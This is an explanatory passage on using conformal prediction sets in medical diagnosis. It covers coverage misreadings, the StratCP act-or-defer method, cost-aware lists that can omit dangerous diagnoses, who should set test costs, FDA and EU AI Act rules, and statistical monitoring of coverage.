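Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that there is no single best way to use a prediction set without further assumptions. A doctor who has an accurate probability for each disease and knows the harm of each possible mistake can find the best action with a calculation like the one for the testing threshold. A prediction set, however, doesn't show which of its diagnoses are more probable, or how probable the omitted ones are.

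The chest-pain patient's first list had a 90% coverage target and included acute coronary syndrome, reflux and pulmonary embolism. Suppose that before seeing it, the doctor put the probabilities of these at 30%, 30% and 10%, muscular pain at 20%, and aortic dissection and pericarditis at 5% each. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to respond to such a list, two of which give the probabilities below.

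| Use of the list | Embolism | Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's opinion before seeing it | 10% | 5% |
| To check that opinion | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| To limit the options | 33.3% | 0% |

A doctor who uses the list to check an opinion assigns a total probability of 90% to the listed diagnoses and 10% to the others, keeping the relative probabilities within each group. Embolism then gets 0.10/0.70 × 0.90, or 12.9%. A doctor who uses the list to limit the options treats the three entries as equally likely and ignores everything else. With the earlier testing threshold of 0.23% for dissection, the first doctor should order a scan of the aorta and the second should not. A doctor who follows the worst-case rule of risk-averse calibration also ignores dissection.

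The best prediction set depends on how the doctor will use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* simulated two extreme users, and real doctors are somewhere between them. One always recognizes the right answer if it is in the set, so only coverage matters. The other picks an entry at random, so the set's length also matters a great deal. With 90% coverage and three entries per set, the first user is right 90% of the time and the second 30%. With 70% coverage and one entry, both are right 70% of the time.

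Doctors may also know something that the model doesn't. Suppose the chest-pain patient has a weaker pulse in one arm, which the model wasn't told. This sign is ten times as common in patients with dissection as in the others. If the doctor knows that the model put the probability of dissection at 4%, the doctor can raise the odds from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of 29%. The doctor can't make this calculation from a list that simply omits dissection.

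This is a good reason to show probabilities with the set, even though the probabilities carry no guarantee. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype interface that shows both for lung cancer. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out the probabilities and the order of the labels, so their results do not show whether the combination works better.

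Hullman and colleagues also object to judging decisions only by how often the final diagnosis is right. A doctor who investigates a possible melanoma may be acting sensibly even if psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis. The experiments described here mostly counted correct answers, so they provide little evidence about whether prediction sets reduce serious harm.

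### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to treat the coverage target as a guarantee for an individual patient. Overall coverage is an average over patients, so the doctor who gave the listed diagnoses a total of 90% made this mistake. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* gives the example of a *Nature Medicine* commentary that described the method as producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy*, a clinical study of the brain disorder normal pressure hydrocephalus, makes the same mistake when it describes conformal prediction as a source of "case-level confidence estimates".

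A single diagnosis on the list can still be wrong, though it is easily mistaken for certainty. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes between two types of lung cancer. When the permitted miss rate was 1%, TRUECAM got 1.9% of its single-diagnosis answers wrong on one dataset. That is much better than the roughly 12.5% before they added conformal prediction, but nearly twice the permitted rate.

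The two rates differ because a list with both cancers cannot be wrong. All the misses must come from patients with a single answer or an empty list. If no list is empty and a share $s$ of patients get a single answer, the error rate among those answers is

$$\frac{\text{overall miss rate}}{s}.$$

A doctor who acts only on single answers needs to know how often those answers are wrong. With a 1% miss rate and single answers for 53% of patients, 1.9% of the single answers are wrong. That share rises to half when the miss rate is 10% and only 20% of patients get single answers, even though the system meets its target in both cases.

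Doctors can also misread a list with several entries as meaning that the patient has all of the diseases, or that each is equally likely. In the lung cancer prototype, a list with both possible responses to treatment means that the measurements did not distinguish between them. The researchers recommend closer monitoring or more measurements for such patients, not a change of treatment.

Hullman also warns against treating the nonconformity score as a detector of unusual patients, as some papers do. The score measures how badly a particular diagnosis fits a patient, according to the model. She also says critics are wrong to reject all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only overall coverage. Other versions offer guarantees for each disease or patient group.

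### StratCP: acting on some patients and deferring others

A doctor who treats patients with clear predictions and orders more tests for the rest needs a guarantee for each group. *Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) presents StratCP, which provides both guarantees. It limits the false discovery rate, the share of wrong predictions among patients selected for immediate action. For the deferred patients, it returns prediction sets whose coverage holds within that group.

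The selection works by estimating how many wrong predictions would exceed each confidence threshold. Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration patients and 200 new ones, and allows 5% of the selected predictions to be wrong. Among the calibration patients, 29 have wrong predictions with confidence above 0.90. Counting one extra error for safety gives 30 in 1,000, so the hospital should expect about 6 such errors among the 200 new patients. If 100 of the new patients have predictions above the threshold, the estimated error rate is 6%, which is too high. At a threshold of 0.95, there are 9 wrong calibration predictions and 60 new patients above the threshold. The estimated error rate is then 2 in 60, or 3.3%, so the doctor can act on those 60 predictions.

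The remaining 140 patients are harder to diagnose than average, so an ordinary cut-off would give them poor coverage. StratCP applies the selection rule to the calibration patients too, and computes the cut-off using only those it would have deferred. This gives the deferred patients, as a group, the chosen coverage, such as 95%. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to group related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, so that the diagnoses in a set are more likely to need similar follow-up.

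Jin and colleagues tested StratCP on eye photographs and on microscope slides of brain tumours. In the eye task, which had 39 possible conditions, StratCP selected 119 patients on average, and 4.8% of the selected predictions were wrong. Standard conformal prediction selected 98, with an error rate of 4.0%. For a tumour mutation called IDH, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong, within the 5% limit, while standard conformal prediction had an error rate of 9.6%.

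The method could also save tests by letting doctors diagnose some patients' brain tumours from an ordinary stained slide, without the molecular test. However, a limit on the share of wrong calls, like a clinical failure rate, does not protect patients with rare diseases, so the hospital would still need to set a minimum coverage for each dangerous disease.

StratCP's guarantees apply to the model's predictions and sets, not to what doctors do with them. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest deferral itself can change a doctor's decision. Showing a set of possible diagnoses should be more useful than a message that the model defers, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

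### What a cost-aware display has to show

Unlike an ordinary differential diagnosis, a list built with test costs can leave out a probable disease just because its test is expensive. This can be misleading, as the chest-pain example shows. Suppose the system uses the cost-ratio rule with a cut-off of 0.20 per $1,000, and the ordinary cut-off is still a probability of 15%. The lung, aorta and endoscopy costs are the same as before, and the other costs are invented.

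| Diagnosis | Probability | Test cost | Probability per $1,000 | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 42% | $100 | 4.20 | Listed |
| Reflux | 25% | $1,500 | 0.17 | Removed because of test cost |
| Embolism | 17% | $500 | 0.34 | Listed |
| Pericarditis | 9% | $300 | 0.30 | Listed because its test is cheap |
| Dissection | 4% | $500 | 0.08 | Not listed, but probable enough to test for |
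| Muscular pain | 3% | $20 (doctor's time) | 1.50 | Listed because it needs no test |

If the doctor sees only the four listed diagnoses, reflux seems less likely than muscular pain, although the model assigns it eight times the probability. Leaving out the endoscopy may be right, since it was not worth its cost in the earlier calculation. But the doctor can treat reflux without an endoscopy, and needs to know that reflux is the second most probable explanation. The display should therefore show which diseases are probable separately from which tests to order.

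The system can find the diagnoses excluded because of test cost by building a second list with the same calibration patients and coverage target, but equal costs for all tests. Any diagnosis that appears only on the second list belongs under the heading "removed because of test cost", which in this example contains only reflux.

This comparison misses dissection, which is too improbable for either list, and it would flag embolism for only one of the two patient types in the earlier clinic. The display therefore also needs a warning for any dangerous diagnosis that is off the list but above its testing threshold, as dissection is by a wide margin.

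When a disease is missing from the set, the doctor's response should depend on why. The disease may be improbable, its test may be expensive, an earlier stage may have removed it, the system may not check for it at all, or the set may have a length limit. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* describes PathAssist Derm, a skin pathology tool that shows at most three diagnoses.

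The display should show the cost the system used next to each removed diagnosis, along with what that cost includes. If a doctor can see that the $500 listed for a lung scan is for a patient with healthy kidneys, they can recognize that the figure is wrong for a patient with kidney disease. A test the patient is having anyway, such as a chest CT that can check for both embolism and dissection, should appear with no additional cost.

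The doctor also needs a simple way to put a diagnosis back on the list. A restore button should add only that diagnosis, because recalculating the list with a new cost could drop other diagnoses and would void the coverage guarantee.

Showing every omitted diagnosis could undo the savings, because AI prompts increased testing in both the strep throat and the pneumothorax experiments. A reasonable compromise is to always show omitted diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss and hide the others behind a line such as "1 diagnosis removed because of test cost". This is a design judgement that a trial would have to compare with a full display.

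The coverage statement should describe the system's record, not the patient's chances: "Across all patients, 90% of these lists include the true diagnosis." When a dangerous disease is not on the list, the display should also show its per-disease coverage, if the hospital has enough cases to estimate it. A doctor who reads that the system lists dissection for only half of the patients who have it will not be reassured when it is missing from the list.

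Zewe reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking for the user's hypothesis first and then using the AI to point out other possibilities. This takes extra time, and in an emergency the warning about dissection should appear immediately. In less urgent cases, recording the doctor's first diagnosis also lets the hospital check, once the true diagnosis is known, how often doctors corrected a mistake after seeing the list and how often they abandoned the right answer.

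## Deciding who sets the costs and who monitors the system

Test costs and the coverage target are clinical policies, even if they look like software settings. In the two-type clinic, embolism stays on some lists if a lung scan costs slightly less than 2 units and disappears from all of them if it costs slightly more, so whoever enters that cost helps decide which patients get scanned. In an earlier example, moving from 90% to 95% coverage cost $8,000 per miss prevented, so a hospital that stays at 90% has decided that this is too much.

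### The same scan at different prices

The lung scan's $500 burden consisted of a $300 fee, $50 for the patient's time, $80 for discomfort, $40 for possible complications and $30 for an escort. No single party bears all of it. Suppose the patient pays 20% of the fee and each scan costs the hospital $120 to run.

| Who sets the cost | What they bear themselves | Cost of the scan to them |
|---|---|---|
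| Patient | A fifth of the fee, time, discomfort, complications | $230 |
| Insurer | The rest of the fee | $240 |
| Hospital with a fixed budget | Scanner and escort | $150 |
| Hospital paid per scan | Scanner and escort, minus the fee | −$150 |
| Clinician | A few minutes | About $0 |
| Manufacturer of the software | Nothing | $0 |

Patients have the strongest claim to decide how much pain and risk should count, because they undergo the tests and suffer from missed diseases. But a patient who pays $60 of a $300 fee has little reason to think about the other $240, or about the next person waiting for the scanner. Someone with severe chest pain can't answer a questionnaire, so the clinic has to collect patients' preferences in advance.

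Clinicians know which diseases kill when missed, and can tell when a standard cost is wrong for a particular patient. They are also more likely to be blamed for a missed embolism than for a needless scan, so they would tend to set test costs low and the coverage target high. If each doctor set their own costs, two patients with the same symptoms could get different lists of possible diagnoses.

A hospital has the calibration patients, runs the scanner and is responsible for the care. Its financial incentive depends on how it is paid. With a fixed budget, it saves money on every scan it avoids. If it is paid per scan, it earns $150 each time, so the scan has a negative cost, which the cost-ratio rule can't use. Entering a very small positive cost instead would put embolism on almost every list.

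The manufacturer knows the software best, and a single default table is the easiest to test. But the manufacturer doesn't know local prices or scanner waiting times. It would also probably favour whatever sells the product, which could be low testing costs for one customer and few missed diseases for another.

### How an insurer's price list can ration tests

An insurer has up-to-date prices for almost every test and sees what all its members spend, which no single doctor or patient does. A public insurer that covers people for life has a reason to find diseases early, since it will also pay to treat diseases found late. A private insurer whose members change plans every few years has less reason, because it pays for a colonoscopy now but a competitor may pay to treat a cancer that was missed. The incentive to skimp on tests is weaker for embolism, since a patient sent home with an undiagnosed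 embolism may be back in hospital within days, at the same insurer's expense.

Even an insurer with good intentions can ration tests through its price list. Suppose half the patients in the two-type clinic have an insurer that pays $180 for a lung scan, and the other half have one that pays $220. The clinic enters these prices in its cost table, with one unit equal to $100, and keeps the 85% coverage target. Type A patients have a 20% probability of embolism, so their ratio of probability to cost is 0.20/1.8 = 0.111 with the first insurer and 0.20/2.2 = 0.091 with the second. The system reaches its target at a cut-off of 0.111.

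| Scan price | Type A list | Type B list | Overall coverage | Embolism coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | Reflux, embolism | Strain, anxiety | 92.5% | 80% |
| $220 | Reflux | Strain, anxiety | 82.5% | 0% |

Because of a $40 difference in price, the system lists most of the embolisms in one group and none in the other. Average coverage is still 87.5%, so the system appears to be working. When an insurer refuses a scan that a doctor has requested, the doctor and patient can dispute the refusal. Here the doctor may never think of requesting the scan, and the insurer may not know that its price list had this effect.

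Leaving out prices also does harm. The language models in Aran and colleagues' study spent well over twice as much on tests as physicians did. Needless tests bring radiation, false alarms and further procedures, and they take up time on shared equipment. If a hospital scans ten patients who each have a 0.1% chance of embolism while ten with a 5% chance wait, it delays the diagnosis of 0.5 embolisms on average to look for 0.01. A system without a cost table doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats an endoscopy and a blood test as equally burdensome.

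This is a good argument for having a cost table, but not for letting an insurer write it. An insurer's list omits the patient's pain, time and risk, and the negotiated fee may have little to do with the resources the scan uses.

Insurers could reasonably supply the fees, patients could supply the values for discomfort and risk, and a hospital committee of clinicians and patients could approve the complete table. The committee should set minimum coverage for each dangerous disease before it sees any prices, so that nobody can trade those minimums for savings. The table's entries should not vary with a patient's insurer. Because the hospital has a financial interest, it should publish the table, the names of those who approved it and the coverage of each dangerous disease. In a country with a national health service, a public body could do this once for all hospitals.

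### US rules on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, a lot depends on whether the software is legally a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from that category. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes of this size.

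To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

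The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include software that prioritizes tests based on a patient's symptoms. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that gives a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, if it meets the other conditions. Software that ranks diagnoses based on a skin photograph is a device.

The chest-pain system would almost certainly be a device too. The FDA lists software that looks for possible heart attacks in electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results as a device. Part of its reasoning is that a doctor making an urgent decision has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

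To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the inputs, explain in plain language how the software works, describe the data and validation studies, and flag missing information about the patient. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this condition, in part because the doctor can't find out which variables influenced the suggestions. A cost-aware system that drops reflux from its list because of the price of an endoscopy, without telling the doctor, would probably fail for the same reason.

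None of the FDA's examples involves test prices. The closest is software that shows doctors a formulary, a list of medicines that an insurer or hospital prefers, often partly because of price. The FDA doesn't regulate that software as a device, so using prices probably doesn't make a program a device by itself. A developer who fully discloses the cost table and works only with non-urgent patients and ordinary records may therefore avoid FDA review. The doctor could then see the prices, but no regulator would have checked whether they cause the system to miss a dangerous disease.

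If the software is a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorize future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely impact.

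Yearly recalibration with a fixed procedure seems to suit such a plan. A new cost table could also fit if the plan limits each price to a tested range and requires a coverage check for every dangerous disease. A plan that let any hospital or insurer enter any price would be much harder to justify, because the manufacturer could not test the results beforehand.

### EU duties and the date for medical devices

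The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include the EU's medical device regulations. Diagnostic software that counts as a device and needs an outside assessment before sale therefore has until 2 August 2028. A system for triaging emergency patients may be an exception, because Annex III lists that use separately.

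Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties may also be reduced before they apply. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) also describes a pending proposal to make the device rules the main framework.

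Under *Article 14* of the Act, on human oversight, as published by the European Commission, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remember that they may rely on it too much. These overseers must also be able to override the output or stop the system. A doctor can't override an omission they don't know about, which is another reason to display the diagnoses removed because of cost.

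*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance between the provider and the organization using the system. The division matters here because doctors need time to read even a well-designed warning from the provider, and only the hospital can give them that time.

The Act also requires automatic logs throughout a system's life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from how people and the system interact. For a prediction set, the log would also need to record whether the doctor added back a diagnosis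 that the set had left out.

### Is a new cost table a new system?

Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a new assessment after such a change. It exempts systems that keep learning after sale if the provider planned and documented the changes in advance. This exception doesn't clearly apply to a committee that edits prices by hand, because the committee isn't a learning system. However, price changes planned in the original assessment could still fall outside the definition of a substantial modification.

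CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, discusses a similar case in which a company uses software to rank job applicants, then changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through settings the vendor provides. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE considers the legal position unclear and suggests that official guidance should settle it. It also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later.

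Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to the system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. A hospital could become the provider by replacing the manufacturer's cost table with an insurer's price list. The safest arrangement under both EU and US rules is for the manufacturer to test a range of prices in advance and for the hospital to stay within it.

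Even a permitted price change needs a new cut-off. Suppose the whole two-type clinic raises its scan price from $180 to $220.

| Scan price and cut-off | Overall coverage | Embolism coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $180, calibrated | 92.5% | 80% |
| $220, old cut-off | 82.5% | 0% |
| $220, recalibrated | 87.5% | 0% |

Recalibration brings overall coverage back above the 85% target by adding anxiety to the type A list, but embolism is still missing from the list. Before installing a new table, the hospital should therefore run it on past patients and reject it if coverage of any dangerous disease falls below its minimum.

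Price changes can also affect other software. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor recalibrates its surgical risk model, and another vendor's alarm system in the same hospital, which uses the model's estimates, may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, if a scheduling program reserves scanner time based on prediction sets, the hospital has to test it with the new sets too.

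### What to record for each patient

The monitoring log should contain:

- the list the doctor saw, with the time and the tests already done
- the model's probability for every diagnosis, including those left off
- the versions of the model and cost table, the cut-off and the coverage target
- any diagnosis the doctor restored or removed
- the tests ordered, their results and their actual costs
- the final diagnosis, how the doctors established it and when

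The last two items usually come from the hospital's own records, so a log that covers only the software isn't enough. With the probabilities for omitted diagnoses, the hospital can work out later how a different cost table would have changed the prediction sets. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, but a hospital can start collecting these data now.

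Some problems can be detected long before the final diagnoses arrive. In the two-type clinic, embolism was on half of the lists when a scan was priced at $180 and on none at $220. If embolism still belonged on half of the lists, the chance of 20 in a row omitting it would be about one in a million. A daily count of how often each dangerous disease appears on the lists would therefore show the effect of a bad cost table almost immediately.

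### How many cases does it take to detect a fall in coverage?

A gradual fall in coverage is harder to detect. Suppose a hospital has a 95% coverage target for aortic dissection and wants to know if coverage has fallen to 85%. It counts the misses among $n$ confirmed cases and raises an alarm if there are at least $c$. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the cases are independent, the number of misses $X$ follows a binomial distribution, and the requirements are

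$$P(X\ge c\mid \text{miss rate }0.05)\le 0.05,\qquad P(X\ge c\mid \text{miss rate }0.15)\ge 0.80.$$

The smallest number of cases that satisfies both is 52, with an alarm at six misses.

| Confirmed cases | Misses that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 95% coverage | Chance of detection at 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 40 | 5 | 4.8% | 74% |
| **52** | **6** | **4.5%** | **81%** |
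| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 94% |

If 1% of chest-pain patients have a dissection, the hospital needs to see about 5,200 chest-pain patients to get 52 cases, which takes 2.6 years at 2,000 patients a year. In that time, the lists would omit about eight dissections at 85% coverage, compared with two or three at 95%.

The hospital can raise the alarm as soon as the sixth miss occurs, without waiting for all 52 cases. This doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm, because six misses within the 52 cases would have raised it anyway. At 85% coverage, the sixth miss comes after about 40 cases on average. Ten hospitals of the same size that pool their records would reach 52 cases in about three months. They should also look at each hospital separately, because if coverage falls to 85% in only one of them, the pooled figure falls only to 94%.

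The calculation uses 95% as a fixed standard. A hospital that instead wants to compare coverage before and after a change, without knowing either figure in advance, needs about 110 cases from each period.

When doctors miss diagnoses, the hospital is much less likely to detect low coverage. Suppose true coverage is 85%, but doctors never identify half of the dissections that the lists omit. Of every 100 dissections, the hospital records 85 that were on the list and 7.5 that were not, so coverage appears to be 92%. The chance of an alarm within 52 recorded cases drops from 81% to 24%. The hospital therefore has to look for missed cases among readmissions, deaths and patients who later went to other hospitals.

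### Limits and who enforces them

A hospital should agree on its limits before it starts using the system, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. The limits below are examples for a system with a 90% overall target and a 95% target for each dangerous disease.

| Sign of trouble | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous disease disappears from the lists | Far fewer appearances than in the previous month | Go back to the old cost table the same day |
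| Overall coverage falls | 62 misses among 500 confirmed patients | Investigate and recalibrate |
| Coverage of a dangerous disease falls | Sixth miss within 52 cases | Put the disease on every list while investigating |
| Tests cost more than predicted | 20% above the forecast | Check the prices and how doctors use the lists |
| A patient is seriously harmed after an omission | One case | Review the case, and stop the system if others are at risk |
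| Recalibration fails | Coverage below target in fresh patients | Withdraw the system |

False alarms will be common. If a hospital monitors 20 diseases separately, each with a 4.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 60% per round. An alarm for a single disease should therefore lead to an investigation and a temporary safeguard, not automatic withdrawal. Recalibration is also the wrong response if the cause is a badly set cost, as the embolism example showed.

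The manufacturer should see the monitoring data, because it may notice the same fault in several hospitals, but it has a commercial reason to keep the system running. The hospital's finance department has a similar reason if the lists are saving money. A named senior clinician with no responsibility for the testing budget should therefore have the authority to switch the system off without waiting for the committee that approved the costs.
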